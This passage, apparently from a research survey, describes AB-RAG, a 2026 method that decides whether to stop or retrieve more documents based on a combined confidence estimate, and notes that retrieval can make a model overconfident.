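*AB-RAG* (2026) applies a similar idea without retraining the model. The system answers, estimates its confidence, and either stops or retrieves more documents within a fixed budget. The estimate combines the model's certainty, the agreement between the answer and the evidence, and the spread of the search engine's relevance scores. The method improved accuracy with capable models, but one of the confidence signals did not suit short answers.

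Search can make a model overconfident, so any such rule also needs a good estimate of confidence after the search. In the illustration, a model that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time would answer and lose 0.2 points on average.
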